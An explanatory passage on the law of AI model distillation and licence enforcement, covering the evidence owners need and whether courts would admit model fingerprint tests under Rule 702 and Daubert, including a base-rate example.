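Most leading AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs of their models. According to Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*, this ban is enforceable only if the customer had clear notice of it and agreed to it, and the provider can identify the customer and has a remedy available. A contract binds only its parties, so if a laboratory buys answers from a reseller, the provider may have a good claim against the reseller but no contract claim against the laboratory. A US court might also find that federal copyright law overrides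 a contractual ban on copying uncopyrighted text. No US or European court appears to have ruled on a contract term against distillation.

If model weights have no copyright, the owner of an open-weight model has to enforce its licence as a contract, and someone who got the weights from another site may never have agreed to it. The owner has an easier claim if the suspect also copied copyrighted code. The evidence an owner needs therefore depends on what they allege.

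| Allegation | What the owner has to prove | Most useful evidence | Likely legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of weights | The suspect model derives from the owner's weights | Comparison of weights, inherited watermark, proof of access | Unfair competition, or trade secrets if the weights were secret |
| Breach of an open-model licence | Derivation, acceptance of the licence and breach of a particular term | Comparison of weights, record of the download, missing notices | Contract, or copyright in the code |
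| Distillation through an interface | The suspect collected answers and broke terms that bound it, and probably also trained on them | Account records, payment details, inherited watermark in the student | Contract, possibly unfair competition |

A fingerprint can help show that one model derives from another, as a licence claim requires, but it doesn't prove a breach, because many licences allow derivatives. In a distillation case, account records may be enough to show that someone broke a ban on automated collection. To recover losses caused by a competing model, the provider would probably also have to show that its own model's answers helped to train the competitor.

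### Would a court accept a fingerprint test?

No court appears to have considered a model watermark or a statistical fingerprint test in an ownership dispute. The judges in the Douyin case compared two models directly, but the published accounts include no false positive rate for the comparison.

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges have also considered whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. A method need not meet all of these criteria, and the opposing side can still challenge testimony that the judge admits.

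Ko's original comparison would probably have failed this test because he had not checked how similar unrelated models were. Kuditipudi and colleagues' method, which relies on a shuffled training order, is in a better position because its false positive rate follows from the random shuffle. The expert would still have to show that the order was random and that the record of it was genuine. Counterfactual prompts would be easier to attack because Wu and colleagues tried them on few independent models. If the claimant chose the prompts, the method would also need safeguards against rigged queries. Germany's civil courts usually appoint the expert themselves, which makes it easier to have a neutral person choose the queries and comparison models.

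When copies are rare, even a test with a low false positive rate may not meet the usual US civil standard of "more likely than not". If a test flags 90% of copies and 1% of independent models, and one in 100 suspects is a copy, a flagged suspect has a 48% chance of being a copy. If other evidence, such as a former employee with access to the weights, raises the probability before the test to one in ten, a flagged suspect has a 91% chance of being a copy.
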